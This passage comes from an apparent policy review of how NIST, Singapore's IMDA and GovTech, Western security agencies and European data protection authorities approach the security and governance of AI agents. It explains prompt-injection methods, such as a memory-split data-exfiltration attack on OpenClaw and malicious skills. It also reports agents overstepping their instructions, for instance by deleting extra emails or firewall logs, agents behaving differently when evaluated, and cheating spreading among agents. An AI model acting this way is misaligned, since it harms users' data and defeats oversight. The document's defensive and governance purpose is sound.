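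Anthropic and Perplexity differ most over harm without an attacker. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to a company's personnel system but works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage. In another example, a user who wants to delete only one person's emails from the past month tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and that person's emails, and the agent deletes both sets. Both agents stayed within their permissions and neither had been hacked. Anthropic argues that existing guidance has no category for such failures, because the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident requires someone to act "without lawful authority". Microsoft made a similar point about that definition, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

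Li and colleagues instead classify accidents under the traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They define an integrity failure as any unintended change to data or any task done in a manipulated or substandard way, including a purchase from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. By this definition, the deleted emails are an integrity failure. If the agent reveals the salaries to someone who should not know them, that could be a confidentiality failure.

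The dispute affects what NIST should do next. NIST can extend its existing guidance if the old categories can cover these risks, but otherwise it needs new terms first. Li and colleagues show that the categories can cover more than Anthropic accepts. But Anthropic has the better argument about practice, since all seven example incidents in NIST's guidance on incident response begin with an attacker. A security team that relied on those examples would have little reason to look for an authorised agent doing the wrong thing.

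Both companies also expect problems when agents delegate to one another. Li and colleagues describe an agent with few permissions inducing one with more access to take actions that the first agent cannot. Anthropic worries that a main agent will trust its sub-agent's report more than the web page the report is based on, so that an attacker's text gains credibility when the sub-agent passes it on. It also notes that sub-agents can improve security by keeping untrusted material away from the main agent.

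### Who should act

Anthropic divides responsibility among several parties. Model developers should make models harder to fool, deployers should isolate agents, limit their access and keep records, and operators of tool directories should vet the tools they list. Because Anthropic holds that the environment matters most once something has gone wrong, much of the responsibility belongs to deployers, including Anthropic itself for Claude Code and Cowork.

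The Frontier Model Forum's concern with unsafe configuration is also consistent with shared responsibility. Li and colleagues are less sure that anyone can assign blame after a failure, because responsibility in a group of agents is spread across many components. They add that some failures happen because users install or run an agent badly. Anthropic specifies who should install which safeguard, but not who should pay when the safeguards fail, the central question in OpenAI's example of the plane ticket to Japan. Sharing responsibility also limits what any single company has to answer for.

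### Approval, standards and the role of government

Anthropic warned CAISI of "consent fatigue", its term for approval fatigue, in sessions where an agent takes hundreds of actions. It wants oversight to rely more on reviewing plans, on questions from the model and on warnings before irreversible actions, while keeping approval of single actions where it still works. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, other companies, including ServiceNow, Intuit and the electronic signature company Docusign, proposed more human oversight when the stakes are higher. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum did not discuss human approval in its answer.

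These proposals are easier to combine than they would be if an agent had to stop before every action. If it stopped only before irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, it would stop about once in 125 actions, which is few enough for a person to read each request. But some agents would stop much more often. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so an agent that answers customers all day would make enough requests to cause fatigue again.

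The developers mostly asked the government for guidance and measurement. Anthropic wanted NIST to define terms, support realistic tests and help companies share what they learn, but not to prescribe designs while agents are changing so quickly. It accepted that regulators might, "where appropriate", include expectations about measurement in their rules. Google asked for shared benchmarks, while Amazon and Microsoft wanted NIST to add to its existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate one. The Frontier Model Forum asked for research and guidance on access to tools, interaction between agents and reliability in high-stakes work. Trade associations urged NIST to keep any guidance voluntary.

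Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a "voluntary" NIST standard will be voluntary in practice. A court may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require it. The standard could then favour companies whose products already match it. The App Association, a trade group, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers.

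In their advice to the US government, companies such as Okta and Cloudflare say each agent should carry credentials that others can verify, and several respondents offered their own systems for this. Anthropic agrees that agents should identify themselves to websites but objects to intermediaries blocking or charging them by default. It argues that developers will have a reason to disguise their agents if honest identification leads to blocking.

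### NIST's work since the consultation opened

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, while the consultation was still open. CAISI leads the initiative, which covers security, identity and the ability of different agents to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists two other early steps: online listening sessions about what keeps organisations from adopting AI, and a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do.

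In May, NIST published an overview of the consultation, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also broadly agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The overview summarises opinion and gives no guidance of its own on securing agents.

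The identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. OpenAI's researchers asked in 2023 who would run a system of agent identifiers, and NIST was still working towards an answer in the autumn of 2026.

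## Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI

Singapore published a framework for organisations that use AI agents while NIST was still collecting advice on how to secure them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced version 1.0 in Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes a policy of setting guardrails while leaving room for innovation. The government also subsidises adoption. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), businesses will be able to claim a 400% tax deduction on qualifying AI spending in 2027 and 2028, capped at S$50,000 a year. IMDA is therefore advising organisations on how to keep control of AI that the government is encouraging them to use.

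### Components, action-space and autonomy

Version 1.0 divides an agent into six components. A simple chatbot can have the first three: a model, instructions and memory. An agent also has planning, tools and protocols. Protocols are standard ways to communicate with tools and other agents. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools on servers that outside parties may run. Version 1.5 adds two components for safety: controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and logging and monitoring.

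IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent may take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can search whichever files it chooses to diagnose a software fault, but cannot edit them, has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and edit files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. A deployer can adjust the two separately. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, as a person does, have an unusually large action-space because they can use programs for which nobody has built them a tool.

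### Five types of harm

IMDA considers the underlying risks familiar, since agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. What changes is the result. When a chatbot invents a fact, it gives a wrong answer. When an agent does so, it may follow an unworkable plan or send the wrong input to a tool. These mistakes become harmful because the agent has access to sensitive data and the power to change things. IMDA lists five types of harm:

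- Erroneous actions: an agent books a medical appointment on the wrong date. A chatbot could only have suggested the date.
- Unauthorised actions: an agent takes a step that company policy reserves for a person. This can happen when its technical permissions are wider than its authority.
- Biased or unfair actions: an agent favours some suppliers, grant applicants or job candidates unfairly. If it can also place the order or pay the grant, nobody has to act on its advice for the harm to occur.
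- Data breaches: an agent reveals confidential information, either because an attacker tricks it or because it fails to recognise the information as sensitive. Permission to read is enough for a leak, and an agent with permission to write can also corrupt the data.
- Disruption to connected systems: an agent deletes a company's working code or overwhelms another system with requests. An agent that can only read could still cause the second problem.

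### Limits set in advance

The first of the framework's four dimensions is to assess and bound the risks before deployment. The impact of a failure depends on how much error is acceptable in the task, which data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Failure becomes more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks and more exposure to untrusted content. Version 1.5 adds two factors, the use of agents from outside suppliers and the complexity of the whole system. It also warns that a fixed, rule-based process suits some tasks better than an agent does.

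IMDA recommends that the organisation then limit agents through least privilege, standard procedures that they must follow, and isolated environments for risky work such as running code. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA concedes that existing identity systems do not handle some cases well, such as an agent that acts for several people with different permissions. Some risk always remains, and the organisation must decide whether that risk is acceptable.

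Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, applied this approach when it replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits some of these cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software.

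The change took 45 days and cut annual licence costs by $121,000. IMDA gives no error rates, so the case illustrates the method without showing that Dayos assigned actions to the right tiers. For example, Dayos treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible, including requests for access. A company can withdraw access that it granted by mistake, but it cannot undo the disclosure of confidential files that someone has already read. The agent also sorts the requests itself. If it mistakes a risky request for a routine one, no engineer will review the request before the agent acts, and a later audit of a sample may miss it.

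### Accountability and approval

The second dimension is to make humans meaningfully accountable. IMDA suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams define protections and simulate attacks, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts with outside suppliers should settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection.

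IMDA proposes four triggers for human approval:

- High stakes: the agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as health care or law, or do something that may create legal liability.
- Irreversibility: it is about to delete data permanently, make a payment or send a message.
- Unusual behaviour: it has chosen a delivery route twice as long as the median, for instance, or opened a database outside its usual work.
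- The user's own limits: the user wants to approve any purchase above a certain sum.

The trigger for unusual behaviour can catch actions that nobody thought to list as dangerous. When the gym assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, the action was unusual and the assistant could not undo it, so two of the triggers should have stopped it, if the software could recognise either condition.

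Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. By default, Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. When it proposes a complex command, it explains the effects in plain language, for example that the command will back up a database without modifying it.

Version 1.5 gives much more attention to automation bias. IMDA's first version advised organisations to train supervisors to spot common failures and to audit their oversight regularly, but did not explain how to do the audit. The new version proposes measuring how often supervisors reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, and looking for supervisors whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Organisations can require a written justification for decisions on high-risk actions. They should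 also make sure supervisors know the subject, since someone who cannot program is poorly placed to review code. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action.

IMDA says a low rejection rate may mean people are approving requests without thinking. But a low rejection rate does not prove inattention, and neither does the approval rate in Claude Code. An organisation could learn more by including some requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many its staff approve.

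### Technical controls and informed users

Under the third dimension, technical controls, IMDA prefers fixed rules in the surrounding software over instructions in the agent's prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the agent's access to it instead of telling the agent to avoid it. Controls that rely on a model's judgement are more useful where a rule is hard to write, as with harmful content.

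Before deployment, organisations should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools and copes with errors. They should run these tests repeatedly in realistic conditions and examine every step as well as the final result. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent this way that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it received. The completed form alone would have revealed the problem but not these reasons. However, IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its behaviour.

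After testing, the organisation should introduce the agent gradually and monitor it. Version 1.5 adds that a new model, a modified tool or a change in the business should trigger another review, because a small change to one agent can affect others.

The fourth dimension is to enable end users to act responsibly. Organisations should tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it fails. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly to keep skills they might otherwise lose. Agents may take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from. Version 1.5 points out that an organisation could then be unable to do critical work by hand when its agents break down.

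### Systemic and multi-agent risks

Version 1.0 covered interactions between agents in two short points, one on errors that spread and one on unpredictable outcomes. Version 1.5 gives them their own section, which begins with problems that even a single agent can cause. An agent may act too fast for its supervisors to intervene, and an early mistake may grow as later steps build on it. In version 1.0, the invented inventory figure passed from one agent to others. Version 1.5 uses it to illustrate how an early mistake grows.

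Other risks arise only when there are several agents. Agents that share memory have more opportunities to leak data. In "agent sprawl", an organisation creates so many agents that it loses track of them. Agents may also fail in the three ways that Hammond and colleagues had described a year earlier: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In IMDA's example of conflict, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while an agent that protects revenue blocks them. Like Hammond and colleagues, IMDA illustrates collusion with pricing software.

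IMDA cites the Australian report by Reid and colleagues for its list of risks, and says researchers are still studying how far these differ in kind from the risks of single agents. It also expects groups of agents to behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone. Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread through a shared record of work, have since supported that expectation.

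IMDA describes the risks of multi-agent systems more fully than the controls for them. Its sample controls are to make agents exchange structured messages instead of free text and to limit the memory they share. These measures can keep a stray instruction from spreading among one company's agents, but they would not affect pricing agents that respond only to public prices. IMDA acknowledges that testing is harder when agents interact across organisations. A deployer sees only its own side of such an interaction, so a competition authority would be better placed to detect collusion.

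### The OpenClaw case

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework's four dimensions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that serves as a personal assistant through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw began as a hobby project and spread rapidly after its release in November 2025. It can use local files, remember earlier work and gain abilities through "skills", files of instructions that users can download from public marketplaces.

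OpenClaw's convenience is closely tied to its risks. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, the agent can open any file that the user's account can open, including files that hold the agent's own access keys. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone who can post. IMDA cites a security company that found 341 malicious skills on one marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical. OpenClaw's developers have fixed many, but new ones keep appearing.

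An attacker can use an agent's memory to split an attack into parts that look harmless. One instruction, perhaps hidden in an email, tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place whenever it prepares a financial report. Another tells it to copy any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Checking either instruction alone may reveal nothing wrong. The agent stores both, and the next time it prepares a report, it sends the data to the attacker.

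IMDA advises against using OpenClaw in its open-source form for payments, sensitive data or critical systems. It says those who do use it should run it on a separate device and divide the work among several agents with narrow roles. Software outside the agent should enforce approval for irreversible actions, because the agent might "forget" a written instruction. The agent should also have no access to the off switch or the logs. Users should test these protections, for example by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it stops before deleting anything.

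These precautions remove some of the convenience that made OpenClaw popular. IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but asks users to make taking the risk "an intentional decision" rather than accept it by overlooking default settings. Some of its advice also requires an engineer, such as routing the agent's internet traffic through an intermediary that inserts passwords only when needed. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed the advice into separate lists for individuals and organisations, which makes it easier to follow at home. People Matters reported that Chinese authorities had gone further in March by telling government agencies and state-owned enterprises to avoid installing OpenClaw.

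### Voluntary guidance and legal liability

The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and IMDA does not promise that following its advice will protect them from liability. Courts or insurers could still give the framework some indirect force by treating it as a measure of reasonable care, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect them to do with NIST's standards. The law firm Baker McKenzie already advises organisations to compare their controls with version 1.5 of the framework.

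IMDA thanks eight government bodies, including the central bank and the competition authority, for their help with version 1.5. Its much longer list of other contributors includes Google, Microsoft, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the banks DBS and OCBC, and many smaller technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although IMDA cites publications by both. The list also has no trade unions or consumer associations. Some of the contributing companies have an interest in the subject. Resaro, an AI assurance company, stands to gain if more organisations have their agents tested, and Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* notes that it publicly backed the framework at its launch.

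### GovTech's framework

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, builds digital services for the state and uses agents in its own work. It published its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in July 2025, six months before the first version of IMDA's framework. Khoo and colleagues designed GovTech's framework for a central team that must oversee many agents in one organisation and cannot study each from scratch.

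The method starts with an agent's capabilities, or what it can do by itself, such as run code, search the internet or make payments. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because several search tools may provide the same capability, and one code-management tool may provide many. The project's website, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, distinguishes baseline risks, which all agents share, from the risks that come with a particular capability, so an agent with few capabilities needs fewer checks.

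Each risk in the draft register has to meet three conditions. It must originate in a component, the system's design or a capability. It must arise because the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it or a tool malfunctions. And it must lead to a recognised safety or security harm. The register lists 46 risks and 88 controls, which it sorts into three levels:

| Level | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
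| 0 | Every organisation must adopt it | Log everything that enters and leaves the model |
| 1 | Organisations should adopt or adapt it | Require human approval for high-impact actions |
| 2 | Recommended for high-risk systems | Read the developer's published account of the model before choosing it |

Khoo and colleagues work through the example of an agent that researches a topic on the web. Its internet access exposes it to prompt injection from malicious websites, a risk that an agent without internet access would not face. They score the impact at 4 out of 5, because a hijacked agent could cause harm beyond its own system, and the likelihood at 5, because an attacker needs no access to that system. The imaginary company in the example must address any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which includes this one. They suggest controls such as a filter that detects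 attacks and a structured search service in place of copying text from web pages.

The thresholds can exclude serious dangers. Under this company's rule, a risk with the maximum impact but a likelihood of 3 would need no specific control. A more cautious company can lower the thresholds, as in another of the paper's examples, but sufficiently rare disasters would still fall below them. Khoo and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

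IMDA adapted its list of components partly from GovTech's work and refers readers to GovTech for more controls, so the two frameworks are not independent. GovTech is more precise about which control addresses which risk, while IMDA says more about dividing responsibility within an organisation, keeping supervisors alert and training staff.

GovTech's own use of agents resembles the gradual deployment that IMDA advises. In October 2025 it gave its employees two programming agents, for low-risk systems only and without access to MCP servers. During the trial, it built central logging and a list of approved servers. The next phase extends the agents to other government agencies and later to contractors. Because frequent approval requests had become a burden, GovTech also let users run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval, much as Anthropic had done. For public services, Techgoondu's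 *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026) quotes a statement that the government will start with low-risk transactions and still offer physical service points.

### Criticism

GovInsider's *Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how* argues that the framework assumes a capacity for continuous monitoring that most governments lack. It recommends that they build agents that need less monitoring, with narrower action-spaces, stricter approval and built-in ways to undo mistakes. IMDA recommends similar limits and accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent. It relies on automated monitoring instead, but someone must still pay for that system and respond to its alerts. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to small organisations, including those in Singapore.

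IMDA includes model developers in its diagram of the supply chain but directs almost all its advice to the organisations that deploy their models. This creates another difficulty, because a deployer can restrict a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection but usually cannot retrain it. In version 1.5, IMDA partly addresses this by distinguishing companies that provide platforms from those that build agents on them, and by telling deployers to demand information about an agent's abilities and how it handles data. If a product lacks adequate security features, the deployer should look for an alternative or give the agent a narrower task.

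The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own system. A small business can restrict its agents in the same way, but it has less power to make a supplier disclose how the agents work.

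## Guidance from cyber security and data protection authorities

Singapore's framework covers security, supervision and staff training together, while cyber security agencies and data protection authorities have narrower tasks. Security agencies look at what an agent could damage or disclose, and data protection authorities look at whether the organisation using it has a lawful reason to handle each person's data.

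### Five categories of security risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The six agencies distinguish agents from ordinary language model systems by underspecified objectives, autonomous action, goal-directed behaviour and long-term plans. This list closely matches the four properties of Chan and colleagues. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

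- Privilege: a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration: a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent still relies on the old permissions and opens account functions that should need a fresh check.
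- Behaviour: an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and, while it is there, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.
- Structure: a small fault in how agents hand over work makes them replan again and again until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true.
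- Accountability: several agents handle a payment together and get it wrong. Each made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

The categories overlap. The firewall scenario depends as much on excessive permissions as on behaviour, and it resembles what the agencies call a "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions gets an agent with more permissions to act for them. Such misuse is hard to detect because the logs record a trusted agent doing what it is permitted to do. The gym booking is more clearly a behaviour risk, and the Australian Signals Directorate cited it in August as an example of goal misalignment.

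The scenarios show how failures could happen, but the agencies give no figures on how often they do. Better testing might provide some, but the agencies are pessimistic about current methods. Small differences in wording can change the results, tests only partly reflect real conditions, and an agent may behave differently during evaluation.

### Controls and low-risk tasks

The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes, so much of the advice adapts familiar controls. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when its task ends. A central system should check the agent's permissions at every request, which would defeat the attack on the customer-support agent. Agents should be unable to write to the logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete them, which would stop the patching agent.

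The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied a teammate's bad work once the system had accepted it, which is a reason to doubt agreement among agents as a safeguard.

The agencies also advise organisations to introduce agents in stages, widen their access only as the evidence supports it, and keep a way to return to an earlier version. They prioritise the ability to contain and reverse mistakes over efficiency gains.

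The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), Canada's own edition of the guidance, keeps this limit. But the agencies conclude by telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later go further. Requiring approval for high-stakes actions would also be of little use if agents never took any. The advice is most consistent if the limit is temporary, and the agencies tell organisations to expect surprises until security practices, tests and standards mature. Some readers of the guidance have already exceeded the limit, since the agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

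The agencies give no simple test for whether a task is low-risk. An organisation has to judge the task and the agent's access together, because even summarising a report carries more risk if the agent can open every other file on the same drive.

The joint guidance creates no legal duties. The agencies say that readers should not treat it as legal advice, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. On 24 July, ASD (2026) issued a much shorter list of controls, including minimum permissions, human approval for sensitive actions and regular attempts to break the agent's defences.

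### The harness

ASD has since paid more attention to the harness. In a mid-2026 update on cyber defence, ASD (2026) concluded from recent test results that a well-built harness can matter as much to a system's abilities as the model inside it. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents that look for software vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

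According to ASD, mid-range models with a good harness can match the results of the best models. This helps both defenders and attackers who have no access to the best models. ASD consulted four of the companies whose harnesses it lists, so its account of what these products can do is not fully independent of their makers.

After addressing the use of harnesses for defence, ASD published guidance on how the harness affects the security, governance and operational risk of agents in general. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness. If prompt injection has no complete fix, something outside the model must limit the damage. For example, a harness could withhold the tool for sending email while the agent reads messages from strangers. ASD's publications on harnesses are also advisory.

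### Papers about a law already in force

Data protection authorities are in a different legal position, because the law they enforce already applies to agents. That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the United Kingdom's own version, the UK GDPR.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report of its "early thoughts" on agents in January 2026. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the ICO states the report is not guidance. In July, the French data protection authority (CNIL) and the French AI and Digital Council (CIANum) published a joint note, which Inside Global Tech describes as exploratory and not setting definitive regulatory expectations. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) had gone further in February, publishing 71 pages of guidance for organisations that use agents to process personal data.

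None of the three texts adds to the law, but a company that ignores them may run an agent that breaches the GDPR. Ignoring the security agencies' advice does not in itself break any rule.

### Purpose, access and memory

Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose (purpose limitation) and use only the data it needs for that purpose (data minimisation). Agents make both principles harder to follow because they are most useful for open-ended tasks. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* raises the concern that organisations will define a purpose so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do.

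The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at first. Some wanted users to choose at the start what an agent may see and to grant more access once it had proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the beginning, because an agent that has more information about its user can do better work. The ICO accepts that context is useful but says organisations must not let an agent see information just because it might help one day.

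The ICO compares managing access in this way to least privilege. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, but data minimisation also covers what happens to the data afterwards. For example, an agent may need to open an email to find the date of a meeting but have no reason to store the rest of the message.

*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), by CNIL and CIANum, distinguishes an agent's context, which it deletes when a task ends, from its memory, which it keeps for later tasks. When several agents work together, each may have its own memory, so a user who deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder may be unable to tell whether every agent's copy is gone. CNIL and CIANum suggest giving each agent a separate memory whose contents expire.

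The most useful addition in AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a more detailed account of how to divide an agent's memory. The options range from keeping everything in a single store and letting the agent choose what to use, to separating the data by purpose, then by case and by user. Separation by purpose would, for example, prevent the agent from retrieving a password that a user supplied for one task during a different task that requires one.

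The security agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, uses of memory and the agent's reasoning. CNIL and CIANum likewise want users to be able to reconstruct which data, agents and outside services a task involved. AEPD agrees that logs help with audits, but warns that they can turn into excessive surveillance of users. If one language model serves many tasks, its logs may also combine information about everyone those tasks concern. Organisations need logs to prove that they follow the law, but the same law requires them to protect and delete those logs.

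### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting someone's application for a flat might have such an effect, but booking a meeting room would not normally. The article allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent assesses how reliable a tenant would be. If the agent draws on many sources and makes its own inferences, one wrong fact can affect the result in ways the tenant will struggle to find, let alone correct.

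Adding an approval point does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. CNIL and CIANum cite the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA for the rule that human intervention must have a real influence on the outcome. Approval fatigue and automation bias can therefore create a legal problem as well as a practical one. If a manager at the lettings company accepts every recommendation without reading it, the company may still be making solely automated decisions.

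The AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision that the organisation in charge makes. It describes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only proposes actions to one that acts while a person observes. On this view, a company cannot blame the technology for a lack of supervision that the company chose.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some British restrictions on automated decisions, according to the law firm Howes Percival. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions, and people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. A company that uses the same agent in London and Paris may therefore have to meet different conditions.

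### The responsible controller

Data protection law places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller is often the agent's deployer, but the terms do not match exactly, because a controller is defined by its decisions about data rather than by its role in building or running the agent.

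The ICO rejects holding the agent itself responsible. It does not expect agents to be conscious or have intentions within the next two to five years, and it says organisations still choose whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept. For agents sold to the public, the ICO places much of the responsibility on suppliers, since few customers would know how to govern an agent or fix its faults.

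CNIL and CIANum agree that there must always be an identifiable controller, but find it harder to divide responsibilities when an agent calls on other agents and outside services. AEPD responds by making the controller map these connections. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* explains that the controller must design and document the data flows. *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that introducing an agent will often change the processing enough to require a new assessment, even for a process that complied before.

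Identifying a controller does not settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. CNIL and CIANum note that the EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. In France, the general rules on fault, contracts and defective products continue to apply. A claimant must still work out where the error began, which is the problem Shavit and colleagues described in 2023 with the example of the unwanted plane ticket to Japan.

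### An agent that reads email and books travel

Suppose a company gives an employee an agent that can read her inbox and calendar, send email and pay with a company card. She asks it to arrange a visit to a client for herself and a colleague. The agent finds the invitation, books flights and a hotel, and emails them both the itinerary. It chooses a hotel with a lift because the colleague mentioned in an old message that he was recovering from surgery, and it stores the reason for future trips.

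A security agency would first ask what an outsider could make the agent do. The agent reads confidential messages and spends money, and anyone could send it hidden instructions by emailing the employee. The company could limit the agent to messages about the trip, cap its spending, issue a separate card number for each purchase and require approval before payment. It should also check who made the booking tool and what the tool can access. On a strict reading of the joint guidance, the company should not use the agent with the whole inbox, which almost certainly contains sensitive information.

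A data protection authority could object even if nobody attacked the agent and the trip went perfectly, because booking a trip does not require reading every message. CNIL and CIANum describe a similar case, in which an agent with access to a user's email, calendar and documents looks at more than it needs, then stores some of it or sends it to outside services. The colleague is a third party who never asked the agent to use his old message. Information about his surgery is health data, which the GDPR protects with stricter conditions, and the company would need a valid legal ground to store it. He should also be able to find out that the agent has this information and, in many cases, have it erased.

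The booking is unlikely to fall under Article 22, but the article could apply if the agent used travel records to decide which employees had broken the spending rules and the company disciplined them on that basis.

The company is the controller, since it decided what the agent was for and which data it could use. The agent's supplier is a processor as long as it handles the emails only on the company's instructions. If the supplier also used the emails to train its own models, it could become a controller for that use, because the purpose would be its own.

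| Fact about the agent | Security agency | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| It reads messages from anyone | A stranger can give it hidden instructions | Senders may not know that an agent handles their data |
| It can pay and send email | This determines how much damage an attack can do | It may send personal data to people who do not need it |
| It remembers the colleague's surgery | An attacker could steal or alter the memory | The company needs a legal ground to keep the information, even if it is secure |
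| A supplier runs the model | A compromise of the supplier could spread to the company | The supplier's role depends on whose purposes it serves |
| It logs every message it reads | The log helps investigators trace an attack | The log is another copy of personal data, which the company must protect and eventually delete |

Security and data protection concerns overlap when an attacker steals an inbox, because the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data secure. They also overlap when an agent makes a mistake that someone must stop quickly. CNIL and CIANum cite an employee of a large technology company who reported that her agent had deleted many of her work emails and that she had struggled to stop it remotely. They suggest a "kill switch" that halts an agent at any time, and the security agencies also recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task. Such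 a switch would protect both a company's records and the people named in them, but only if somebody noticed the problem in time.

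## China's agent policy and the EU AI Act

On 8 May 2026, a week after the six security agencies issued their joint guidance, three Chinese government bodies published a national policy devoted to AI agents. The policy sets no penalties of its own. Breaches of the EU AI Act, by contrast, can lead to heavy fines, but agents are not its focus.

### What the Chinese policy promotes

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the policy with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Its formal title begins "Implementation Opinions", and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of it. The three bodies define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.

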